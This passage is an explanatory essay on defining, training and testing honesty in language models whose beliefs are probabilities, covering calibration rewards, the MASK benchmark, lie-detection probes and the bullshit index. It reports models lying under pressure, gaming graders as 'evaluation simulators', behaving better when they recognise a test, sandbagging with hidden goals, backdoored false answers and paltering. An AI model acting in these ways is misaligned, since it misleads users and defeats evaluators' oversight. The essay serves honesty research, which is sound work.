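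This reward is closely related to the threshold rule. Multiply the threshold rewards by 1 − *t*, so that a right answer earns 1 − *t* and a wrong one loses *t*. Now imagine one user for every threshold from 0 to 1, each of whom acts on an answer only if its stated confidence is above her own threshold. Adding up over all the users, a right answer with stated confidence *q* earns

∫ (from 0 to *q*) (1 − *t*) d*t* = *q* − *q*²/2,

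and a wrong one earns −*q*²/2. Doubling these gives exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues use, as He and colleagues also prove. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a similar reward by averaging over users' tolerance for risk. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) proves a more general result, that a model can't gain by misstating its confidence under any continuous weighting that gives some weight to every threshold.

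So a developer who can't justify a single cut-off doesn't need one. She still has to choose the weights, which determine whether an error in the stated confidence is penalized more near 0.5 or near 1, but a model scores best by reporting its real credence, whichever weights she picks.

Damani and colleagues tested their combined reward on Qwen2.5-7B, using 20,000 HotpotQA questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. They then measured the average gap between the model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that were right. The gap was 0.37 for a model trained only to be right and 0.03 for one trained with the combined reward. The two models' accuracy was nearly the same, at 63.0% and 62.1%. Asking the first model to analyse its uncertainty, without changing the reward, reduced its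 gap only to 0.34.

The improvement only partly carried over to other material. On six other sets of questions, the gap was 0.46 for the model trained only to be right, 0.40 for the original model and 0.21 for the model trained with the combined reward. On these sets, the last model's confidences in competing answers to the same question often added up to more than 1, so they can't all have been faithful reports of one coherent set of credences.

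He and colleagues compared this method with their own by discarding any answer whose stated confidence was below the threshold. Across all test questions, the stated-confidence method had a better average score with the smaller model (0.235 against 0.214) and a worse one with the larger (0.236 against 0.261). Its confidences also came only in steps of 0.1, so a threshold between two steps would have discarded the same answers as the higher step.

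Che and colleagues recommend the same combination with more weight on being right. With equal weights, the expected reward *c*² is nearly flat close to 0, so a model gains little reward by improving on questions where it has almost no idea. Giving 2 points for a right answer fixes this. In their experiments, the small model's share of usable answers rose from 47% to about 80%, and the larger model's reached 98%. But they read the confidence from the model's activations, so the result doesn't show that a model would state the same figure.

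All these methods require questions with known answers, which are expensive to collect. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, reduced the number of these questions needed by training in two stages. They first taught a small component added to the model to predict how often 20 sampled answers would agree with the model's main answer, which requires no known answers. They then adjusted this prediction to match how often the model was right, using 1,000 questions with known answers. This worked about 98% as well as training on all of their more than 560,000 questions with known answers.

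Ni and colleagues describe the whole procedure as aligning a model's honesty, but its two stages have different targets. The first trains the component to report something like the model's own credence. The second corrects that report against the facts. If the assistant's answers about trains agree 80% of the time but are right 60% of the time, the second stage lowers the reported confidence from 0.8 to 0.6. The lower figure is more useful to a traveller, but if the assistant's credence really is 0.8, then 0.6 is a correction of its opinion and not an honest statement of it.

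### Rewarding the effect on the listener

To train on expected epistemic damage, a developer can reward the fall in the listener's Brier score. The traveller starts at 0.5, where her score is 0.25 whatever the facts are. The plain reply moves her to 0.9, so her score falls by 0.24 if the train leaves at 23:40 and rises by 0.56 if it doesn't. With a credence of 0.6, the assistant expects a reward of 0.6 × 0.24 − 0.4 × 0.56 = −0.08.

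If the assistant says "60% likely" and this moves her to 0.6, the reward is +0.09 or −0.11, and the expected reward is +0.01. Because the Brier score is proper, no other number she could adopt would give a higher expected reward.

For a plain assertion, this is equivalent to the threshold rule. The penalty of 0.56 is 2.33 times the reward of 0.24. That is the ratio for a threshold of 0.7, the midpoint between the traveller's two credences. In general, if an assertion raises a listener's credence from *h*₀ to *h*₁, and *m* is the midpoint, the assistant gains 2(*h*₁ − *h*₀)(1 − *m*) if the claim is true and loses 2(*h*₁ − *h*₀)*m* if it is false. The developer doesn't have to choose a threshold, but she has to know how much the assistant's words change listeners' credences.

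Training would probably require a second model to play the listener. Damani and colleagues describe work by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, who based a speaker model's reward on how confident it seemed to a listener model. The reward then depends on how trusting the simulated listener is. If the plain reply moved her only to 0.7, the midpoint would be 0.6 and the expected reward would be 0. An assistant trained with a sceptical listener could therefore learn to be blunter than is good for more trusting users.

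The rewards for helping are also small when the assistant's credence is middling. At 0.6, stating the probability earns only 0.01 more than silence. At 0.99, the plain reply earns 0.23 and "99% likely" earns 0.24, while a "perhaps" that leaves the traveller at 0.5 earns nothing. The listener reward therefore discourages hedging mainly when the assistant is nearly sure, which is also when hedging withholds the most information.

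### Over-hedging and training on hedges

The threshold rule has no obvious way to score a hedged answer such as "The last train probably leaves at 23:40". Suppose a grader gives a hedged answer the full point if it is right and treats it as an abstention if it is wrong. At a credence of 0.6, the expected reward for hedging is 0.6 at every threshold, while the plain answer's is 0.2 at a threshold of 0.5. Even at a credence of 0.99, hedging earns 0.99 and the plain answer 0.98, so the model should hedge every answer. If the grader instead ignores hedges, the model gets no reward for using them.

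Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" are an incomplete set of categories. Che and colleagues limit their claims to grading by a program, because a judge model that rewards hedged text weakens the incentive to report real confidence.

When a model over-hedges, claims it describes as 60% likely turn out true much more than 60% of the time, the opposite of what happens with overconfidence. A developer won't see this in the error rate, and a grader who forgives hedged errors will report an improvement.

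In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained a model by imitation instead of rewards. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions and estimated the model's confidence in each answer, which was higher when fewer of the others contradicted it. They then rewrote every answer with a matching hedge, using "likely" for confidence between 0.55 and 0.70 and "certain" above 0.90, and trained the model to imitate the rewritten answers. An assistant with a confidence of 0.6 would learn to say that the last train "likely" leaves at 23:40.

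The average faithfulness score (cMFG) of one model with 13 billion parameters rose from 0.52 to 0.78 on new questions from the same source, and reached 0.76 and 0.77 on two other sets. Accuracy fell by between 0.5 and 3.6 percentage points. But a model can score 0.75 by using the same hedge for every answer. The new scores are barely higher, so they are weak evidence that the model hedges more when it is less confident. The examples that Eikema and colleagues print are more encouraging, because their wording varies with the model's confidence.

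Some of the trained model's answers are strange. When asked who directed the film *Two of Us*, it replied that it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley did. Answering "Bryan Elsley" without the hedge would be a lie under the comparative condition, and the hedge makes the answer honest. But the hedged answer doesn't tell the user much, and "I don't know" might have been just as useful.

This training does not depend on whether the model's answers are true, so a model that consistently repeated an error or a lie would learn to call it certain.

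### Answers that satisfy the grader

Most of the rewards in this section depend on whether an answer is true, not on whether the model believes it. If the assistant has a credence of 0.2 in 23:40, says "23:40" anyway and is right, it receives the full point. The prisoner in Sartre's story, who accidentally told the truth while trying to lie, would receive it too. An assistant that sincerely gives its best guess and is wrong receives the penalty.

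Over many answers, this matters less than it seems. Friedl and colleagues explain that rewarding true answers gives an agent a reason to be honest, because stating what it thinks most probable gives it the best chance of being right. Similarly, a referee whose calls are all checked against perfect video after the match does best by calling what he thinks he saw, even though some of his calls will be wrong.

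However, the reward in training depends on how often the assistant is right, not on how confident it is. Suppose the assistant has a credence of 0.6 in each of a group of claims, 90% of which are true. At a threshold of 0.75, asserting them plainly gets an average reward of +0.6, so training reinforces it. The assistant's credence may rise to match its record, or it may learn to sound sure of things it still doubts, and the reward is the same either way.

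A harder problem is that a model might learn to give the answers its grader would accept. Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an *evaluation simulator*. If the developer checks answers about trains against the published timetable, and the trains ran to the timetable on every night used in training, an honest assistant and an evaluation simulator would give identical answers and earn identical rewards. They would differ only later, on a night with engineering work, when the honest assistant would say "23:10", the time it thinks most likely, and the simulator would say "23:40", the time in the timetable.

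Friedl and colleagues prove that if a grader's mistakes during training follow a pattern the agent can learn, every agent that performs as well as possible is an evaluation simulator and therefore dishonest. If the mistakes are random, an agent that can't predict them may still do best by being honest.

The second theorem covers a grader who makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations. If the training method doesn't select among agents that perform as well as possible in training, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. Perfect feedback on behaviour therefore can't guarantee honesty.

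The proofs depend on several assumptions:

- The agent is as capable as possible, meaning that it chooses the best available policy even when conditions in its environment change.
- The agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, and each question clearly refers to one of them.
- The agent is never mistaken about what it directly observes.
- An honest answer is a best guess, so the theorems concern plain answers and not stated probabilities.

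The first theorem also requires that the agent's answer affect only its reward, and that the best policy depend on how the environment behaves. It holds for almost all environments of this kind.

The assumption about shared variables strengthens the result if anything, since a model that divided up the world differently would be harder to question. A more important limit is that the second theorem shows only that training may produce a simulator, not how likely that is. Real training methods are more likely to produce some agents than others that perform equally well. This bias could favour honesty, but nobody can confirm that from behaviour in training alone.

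Having the assistant state a probability doesn't solve the problem. Suppose training does include nights with engineering work, and the developer still grades by the timetable. The assistant has seen a notice and has a credence of 0.3 that the last train leaves at 23:40, but it is 95% sure that the timetable shows 23:40. Under the reward that Damani and colleagues use, answering "23:40, 95%" earns an expected reward of 0.90, while answering "23:40, 30%" earns 0.48. The assistant would look well calibrated to the developer, because its stated confidence would match how often she marks its answers correct.

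The theorem does not rule out methods that use more than behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues suggest basing feedback on interpretability, the study of models' internal workings. A developer could reward the assistant when its answer agrees with a probe's estimate of its credence. That would finally compare the answer with the belief. But the probe would make mistakes too, and a capable model might learn to make its answer and the probe's estimate agree without reporting its actual credence.

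### What developers have written down

Companies also describe in words how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version includes "Do not lie" and "Express uncertainty" as separate instructions. The first is a user-level rule, while the second is only a guideline.

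This division is close to Marsili's. If "lie" has its ordinary meaning, the first rule is closest to the comparative condition, which the assistant's plain reply at a credence of 0.6 satisfies. The second is closest to the requirement that expressed confidence match the speaker's own, which the plain reply violates. To make the rewards reflect the same ranking, a developer would penalise assertions at credences below 0.5 heavily and overconfident assertions above 0.5 more lightly.

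Anthropic's standard of honesty for its model Claude is closer to a norm of assertion that varies with the stakes than to a list of rules or a fixed cut-off. *Claude's new constitution* refers to the "high standards of honesty" that the company wants Claude to hold as part of being an ethical agent who shows judgement and sensitivity in real decisions. *Claude's Constitution* explains that it uses words normally reserved for humans because Anthropic expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts. Under a norm that varies with the stakes, the plain reply at 0.6 would be improper.

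## Testing a model for dishonesty when its beliefs are probabilities

A test may have only a thousand or so questions, so it is practical for a tester to find out what the model believes about each one, as it isn't for a developer during training. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Ren, Agarwal and colleagues introduced the best-known test that does this. MASK, short for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge, checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says without pressure.

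### How MASK finds a lie

Ren and colleagues define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that someone accept it as true. They don't check for the intent. Instead, they write scenarios in which a false answer would plausibly deceive somebody, such as drafting a press statement. Each example concerns one checkable fact, for instance whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, and the test has four steps:

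1. The model responds to a *pressure prompt*, which a person wrote to give it a reason to say something false.
2. In a separate conversation with neutral instructions, the model answers a direct question about the fact three times. If the fact is a yes-or-no matter, it also answers two related questions.
3. A second model, the judge, reads each reply and records which answer it gives, if any.
4. A program compares the answer under pressure with the neutral answers. If they differ, the model has lied.

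The full MASK set has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. To check the judge, the researchers labelled 150 by hand, and the test's final verdicts matched their labels in 86.4% of cases. They also asked GPT-4o, outside the role it had been playing, whether it had just told the truth. Excluding evasive replies, its answers matched the test's verdicts 83.6% of the time. These results are decent evidence that MASK detects something real when the verdict is clear.

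### The cut-off inside MASK

The definition doesn't mention probability, but the procedure includes a cut-off. If the neutral answers conflict, the researchers record that the model has "no belief", and nothing it says about that fact can count as a lie. They record a non-committal reply to the pressure prompt as an evasion, which isn't a lie either. The honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies, so both outcomes raise it.

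The cut-off depends on how the model answers neutral questions. If there are two possible answers and the model gives one of them in a proportion *a* of samples, the chance that three samples agree is *a*³ + (1 − *a*)³. This is 0.97 when *a* is 0.99, 0.73 when it is 0.9, and 0.28 when it is 0.6. If the assistant has a credence of 0.6 in a 23:40 departure and gives that answer in 60% of samples, MASK will usually record no belief.

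A model with the same credence that always states its best guess would say "23:40" all three times, and MASK would record a settled belief. Saying "23:10" under pressure would then count as a lie under both MASK and the comparative insincerity condition. A third model might reply "probably 23:40" each time. The judge looks for a definite answer, so it would probably find none. In that case, MASK would not count anything the model said under pressure as a lie, because the model had expressed its doubts beforehand.

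These rules greatly affect the scores. The table gives the percentages that Ren and colleagues report for three models, together with two ways of turning them into a score.

| Model | Honest | Lie | Evasion or no belief | 1 minus lies | Honest share of clear verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 86.9 | 51.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 73.4 | 64.2 |
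| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 33.7 | 55.5 | 32.9 |

Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model whose beliefs were right about only 23% of the facts, beats Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the official score, mostly because it rarely produced a clear pair of answers to compare. Claude is ahead on the last measure, which a reader proposed in the comments on the LessWrong version of *The MASK Benchmark*, arguing that evasion is neither clearly honest nor clearly dishonest. The researchers replied that they report a similar measure, which excludes cases where the model has no belief but keeps evasions.

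Excluding the cases where a model has no stable belief weakens one of the paper's main findings. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to have lower honesty scores, with a rank correlation of −0.60. Without these cases, the correlation is still negative but weaker, so part of the original result came from small models having no stable beliefs to contradict. The exclusion makes comparisons between models fairer, but it also discards the claims a model is unsure about.

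### Scores since 2025

The models in that table are now old, and so are the headline figures from the same tests, the highest of which was 63% lies, for Grok 2. On Scale AI's *MASK* leaderboard, which uses the 500 private examples, the best honesty score in September 2025 was 96.13. It was 96.28 on Scale Labs' *MASK*, the October 2026 version of the same leaderboard, so the best models had little room left to improve.

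Scale Labs acknowledges that the score goes up when a model's beliefs are unclear, and says that evasions and missing beliefs make up roughly 25% to 35% of results. The top model lied in 3.7% of all examples. If that range holds for it, it lied in 5.0% to 5.7% of the examples with a clear verdict. The judge's mistakes matter more when the rate of lying is this low. If its verdicts were still wrong as often as in the hand-labelled sample, wrong verdicts would outnumber lies. The judge may well do better on recent models, but someone would have to label a new sample to find out.

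A developer can also change the score by changing what counts as a lie. In 2025, xAI measured deception with the ordinary version of the test (*Grok 4.1 Model Card*, 2025). The LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports that the company's risk framework set a limit of 50% dishonesty, and that a coding model released a week later scored 71.9%. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* gives a dishonesty rate of 1.90%, up from 0.67% for Grok 4.5, but these scores come from "MASK-Rectified", a version that no longer counts replies in which the model is obviously and knowingly playing a role. The change is reasonable, because lines spoken in a role aren't assertions. But without scores for the same model on both versions, nobody can tell how much of the fall since 2025 comes from the new grading.

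Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the results very tentative, and they concern cheating in one environment, not lying. Still, a low lie rate in a test is weaker evidence about ordinary use if the model can tell it is being tested.

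### What newer tests accept as evidence of belief

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, set aside the question of intent and look for *knowing falsehoods*, which are statements the model believes to be false. Like the lie in Sartre's story, a knowing falsehood can turn out to be true. They accept any of three kinds of evidence that a model believes a claim:

- **Context:** the conversation contains clear evidence for the claim, such as a search result that states it.
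- **Neutral questioning:** the model asserts the claim "with high probability" once the researchers remove whatever was pushing it to say the opposite.
- **Training:** the model did well on training material that it could have learned only by taking the claim to be true.

If the assistant has just looked up tonight's timetable, found 23:10, and told the traveller 23:40, its reply is a knowing falsehood by the first criterion. Anyone can see this from the transcript alone, so such cases are easy to collect, and the same labelled example can be used with any competent model. Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled 163,016 transcripts, with and without falsehoods of this kind, and used them to train probes that read a model's activations.

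All three criteria still treat belief as yes-or-no. An assistant that had found two conflicting timetables would have no clear belief by the first criterion, and the second doesn't define "high probability". To settle this in one experiment, researchers asked each model multiple-choice questions ten times and kept only those it answered identically every time. They then gave the model a hint pointing to a different answer and tested whether a probe could detect when it had gone against its own belief.

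That filter is much stricter than MASK's. The table shows how often a question would pass each filter, assuming two possible answers and independent samples, and ignoring MASK's related questions.

| Share of samples giving the usual answer | Three out of three agree | Ten out of ten agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 28% | 0.6% |
| 0.8 | 52% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 35% |
| 0.95 | 86% | 60% |
| 0.99 | 97% | 90% |

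A second experiment used politically sensitive questions that Chinese models tend to answer falsely. A judge model rated, from 0 to 100, how confident it was that each response contained a falsehood, and the researchers kept only responses that scored above 90 or below 10.

Detection worked very well on the cases that remained. The usual measure is the *AUROC*, the chance that a detector ranks a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the political questions, every type of probe scored at least 0.98 for all but the smallest model. People building detectors need labels they can trust, so it makes sense for them to choose clear cases. But the result doesn't show how the same probe would treat an assistant that says "23:40" when its credence in that answer is 0.6.

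The probe had more trouble detecting hidden goals. The researchers tested it on eight models that they or others had trained to pursue a secret goal and deny having it. It scored above 0.9 on five of them, but only 0.63 on one trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not believe it has the goal, in which case its denial is sincere. The probe's score rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour, and a second method of reading activations gave the explanation some support. The explanation is plausible, but testers need evidence of belief that doesn't come from the detector they are testing. Otherwise they could excuse any missed lie by saying that the model believed it.

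*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar et al., 2026) collects lies from seven settings and four open-weight models so that researchers can compare lie detectors. It includes models with a *backdoor*, which are trained to behave differently when a trigger appears. These models normally answer yes-or-no questions correctly but give the wrong answer when the message contains an irrelevant detail, such as a woman's name. A study of models' confidence casts doubt on the assumption that the correct answer is the model's belief and the wrong one is a lie.

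### Separating belief from commitment

The study is by Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*. They had models rate each of their answers twice. The first rating, *belief*, was how likely the answer was to be correct. The second, *commitment*, was how firmly the model could defend it if challenged, whether or not it was true. The models chose from ten ordered categories, which the researchers converted to 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. They then calculated

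gap = commitment − belief.

This is close to Marsili's comparison between the confidence a sentence expresses and the confidence its speaker holds, except that the model supplies both numbers. A positive gap means the model would defend the answer more firmly than it believes it.

The researchers tested Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash on scenarios from three collections, including MASK. They asked for a false answer in only some of the prompts. A separate model classified each response as deceptive or not, based on both the reasoning and the answer.

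When the models were asked for a plain or an honest-seeming falsehood, average belief in the deceptive answers ranged from 0.05 to 0.12, and commitment from 0.21 to 0.52. Telling the models to sound as certain as possible raised commitment and left belief almost unchanged. On one set of scenarios, Qwen's commitment rose from 0.44 to 0.85 while its belief fell from 0.07 to 0.05, the lowest value the scale allows.

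When nobody asked for a falsehood, the average gap for Qwen and GLM was positive for deceptive responses in all eight comparisons (0.03 to 0.31) and negative for other responses. The researchers also showed these models their own answers in a new conversation, without the original instructions. The models' average belief in the deceptive answers was then 0.16 to 0.56, depending on the model and the scenarios, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for the other answers.

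The definitions disagree about credences in the range of 0.16 to 0.56. The requested falsehoods are lies on nearly any definition. But a test that counts only credences under 0.1 as disbelief would not classify many of the unrequested ones as lies, and at the top of the range a model thinks its "deceptive" answers are slightly more likely to be true than false. The cut-off therefore matters most for deception that arises without an instruction, which is the kind developers most want to find.

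People compared pairs of deceptive answers without seeing the commitment ratings, and in 78% of comparisons they said they would be more likely to follow the answer with higher commitment. The answers may have differed in other ways too, so this doesn't show that commitment itself persuaded them.

Low belief detected deception better than low commitment or the gap did. When the prompt didn't request a falsehood, low belief had an AUROC of 0.88 and 0.86 for Qwen on two sets of scenarios, and 0.72 and 0.83 for GLM. Scores reached 0.99 when the researchers pooled these responses with requested falsehoods, though differences between the prompts may account for some of that. Unlike a probe, this method needs only the ability to ask the model a question.

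It failed on some of the backdoored models from Liars' Bench. Six of twelve combinations of model and trigger behaved as intended and produced 877 false answers. When the trigger was a woman's name, versions of Gemma and Qwen gave their false answers an average belief of 0.84 and 0.87. For the Qwen version, belief, commitment and token probabilities all did about as well as guessing, with AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56.

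Asad and colleagues say that these models behave as though they believe the false answers. If they do believe them, the answers are errors, and a belief-based detector should not flag them. But the training may instead have taught the models to misreport their beliefs along with the answers, in which case the detector has missed hundreds of lies. The result also depends on where the tester measures belief. A tester who asks without the trigger, as MASK asks without the pressure, finds a belief that contradicts the triggered answer and records a lie, while one who asks in the same conversation finds agreement and records none. A tester can't tell from ratings alone which reading is correct, and so should publish both results.

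### Correlating belief with assertion

Another approach avoids judging individual statements. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, wanted to measure indifference to truth, as Frankfurt described it. They ask a model about many claims, estimate its credence in each from the probability of the first token in its reply to a multiple-choice question, and record whether it affirms the claim (1) or denies it (0). They then calculate the correlation *r* between the credences and these verdicts:

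*r* = √(*q*(1 − *q*)) × (average credence when affirming − average credence when denying) / *σ*,

where *q* is the share of claims the model affirms and *σ* is the standard deviation of its credences. The *bullshit index* is 1 − |*r*|. It is near 1 if what the model says has little to do with what it thinks. An honest model has an *r* near 1 and a consistent liar has one near −1, so both have a low index, and the sign of *r* distinguishes them. This fits Frankfurt's point that a liar pays attention to the truth.

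The researchers used the index on a shopping assistant before and after training that rewarded it for satisfying customers. The index rose by 0.285. The assistant also became more likely to claim that a product had the feature a customer wanted, from 12% to 68% of the time when it knew the feature was missing, and from 21% to 85% when it had no information either way. These were small Llama models, but a test that drops cases of "no belief" would discard many of their unfounded claims, which were most common when the assistant had no information.

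The most harmful behaviour in that study after training was *paltering*, or misleading people with true statements. It reduced the value of customers' purchases more than unsupported claims did. Even a complete record of false statements would not include paltering, and an assistant can palter with a credence of 1 in everything it says.

### Six assertions, rescored

This example shows how much a result can depend on the choice of definition. Suppose a model makes six plain assertions, with credences of 0.05, 0.3, 0.45, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.95, and each one raises a listener's credence from 0.5 to 0.9, as the assistant's reply does for the traveller. The expected damage is calculated using the Brier score.

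| Credence | Disbelief means under 0.1 | Comparative condition (under 0.5) | Expected damage | Certainty norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | fails | fails | 0.52 | fails |
| 0.3 | passes | fails | 0.32 | fails |
| 0.45 | passes | fails | 0.20 | fails |
| 0.55 | passes | passes | 0.12 | fails |
| 0.65 | passes | passes | 0.04 | fails |
| 0.95 | passes | passes | −0.20 | fails |
| **Number failing** | **1** | **3** | **5 (damage above 0)** | **6** |

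The same six sentences give a failure rate of 17%, 50%, 83% or 100%. These rates don't all measure lying, so calling each of them "the dishonesty rate" would give four incompatible descriptions of one model.

MASK could give three different results for these assertions, depending on how the model answers neutral questions. If the model always states its best guess, MASK counts three lies. If the model gives a definite answer only when its credence is below 0.1 or above 0.9, and hedges otherwise, MASK counts one. If the model's answers vary in proportion to its credence, the expected number of lies is about 1.5, and about three other assertions would be expected to count as "no belief". These figures ignore the related questions. The official honesty scores would be 50%, 83% and 75% respectively, although the model said the same things under pressure in all three cases.

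The bullshit index can't be calculated for the six claims because the model affirmed all of them, and a correlation needs some denials. If it had instead affirmed the three claims above 0.5 and denied the other three, it would have given its best guess every time. The index would still be 0.20 rather than 0, because yes-or-no verdicts can't match a spread of credences exactly. The index would be 0.30 if the model affirmed everything except the claim at 0.05, and 0.27 if it denied everything except the claim at 0.95. These two scores are close, even though the first habit would leave travellers waiting for trains that never come and the second would send them home in taxis they didn't need.

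### How to report a test

A tester can't remove the choice of definition, but she can let readers see what depends on it. The following procedure would do most of the work:

1. **State the definition.** Name the condition that an answer must fail, and how the test estimates credence. Use "lie" only for a condition close to the ordinary meaning of the word.
2. **Report the failure rate at every cut-off.** For each value from 0 to 1, give the share of plain assertions that the model made with a lower credence. For the six assertions, this is 17% at a cut-off of 0.1, 50% at 0.5 and 83% at 0.7.
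3. **Keep the claims with middling credences.** Record an estimate such as 0.6 with its margin of error, instead of "no belief". If different ways of asking give conflicting estimates, count those cases separately and don't add them to the honest ones.
4. **Report abstentions and hedges separately.** Give the number of lies as a share of all questions and as a share of plain assertions. Judge hedged answers by whether the hedge matches the credence.
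5. **Check what the model knows.** Report how often its beliefs are true, and compare versions of a model on claims in which they have similar credences.

The second step matters because which of two models looks more honest can depend on the cut-off. Suppose one model makes 100 plain assertions, 10 of them with a credence of 0.05 and 90 with a credence of 0.95. Another also makes 100, 40 of them with a credence of 0.45 and 60 with a credence of 0.95. At a cut-off of 0.1, the first model fails 10% of the time and the second never fails. At 0.5, the first still fails 10% of the time, but the second fails 40% of the time. If the tester reported only one of these cut-offs, that choice would determine which model looked more honest.

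The fourth step gives two shares so that a model can't appear honest just by declining most questions. If a model declines 90 questions out of 100 and lies in 5 of its 10 plain answers, it has lied on 5% of the questions and in half of its assertions. The first share shows how often users would encounter a lie, and the second shows how far they could trust an answer.

### Telling honesty from knowledge

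Tests that only mark answers right or wrong reward knowledge rather than honesty. Ren and colleagues made this criticism of earlier honesty tests, and their data support it. The accuracy of models' beliefs rose with the computation used to train them (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure did not improve. MASK avoids the problem by comparing a model's statements with its beliefs instead of with the facts.

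The same problem arises in a milder form when the test measures credences. Suppose the assistant answers every question with a plain assertion, and its credence is 0.6 for half the questions and 0.99 for the other half. The answers at 0.6 harm a listener like the traveller in expectation, so the assistant fails on 50% of questions. Its developer then trains it on better timetables, which raises the share of questions with a credence of 0.99 to 80% and lowers the failure rate to 20%. Users are better off, but the assistant is no more careful about what it asserts, because it still makes a plain assertion whenever its credence is 0.6.

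Comparing answers at similar credences reveals this. Among questions where the assistant's credence is 0.6, the failure rate was 100% both before and after the training. If the assistant had learned to hedge when unsure, that rate would have dropped even if it had learned nothing new about trains. The comparison needs enough questions in each credence band, which is another reason to keep the questions with middling credences.

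An experiment is cleaner if it changes a model's behaviour without teaching it anything. In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) added a signal associated with honesty to models' activations as they answered MASK's prompts. The honesty of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 20.8% to 38.0%. New knowledge is unlikely to explain the increase, because the method involved no further training.

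It is not entirely clear what improved. The starting figure is close to the 18.8% of explicitly honest answers that Ren and colleagues found for the same model, and far from its official score of 76.5%, so the 38.0% is probably a share of explicitly honest answers too. That share can rise because the model lies less, because it evades less, or because its neutral answers become more consistent and fewer cases count as "no belief". Only a drop in lying is plainly a gain in honesty. Publishing the lies, evasions and missing beliefs before and after the change, along with the accuracy of the neutral answers, would show which of these happened.
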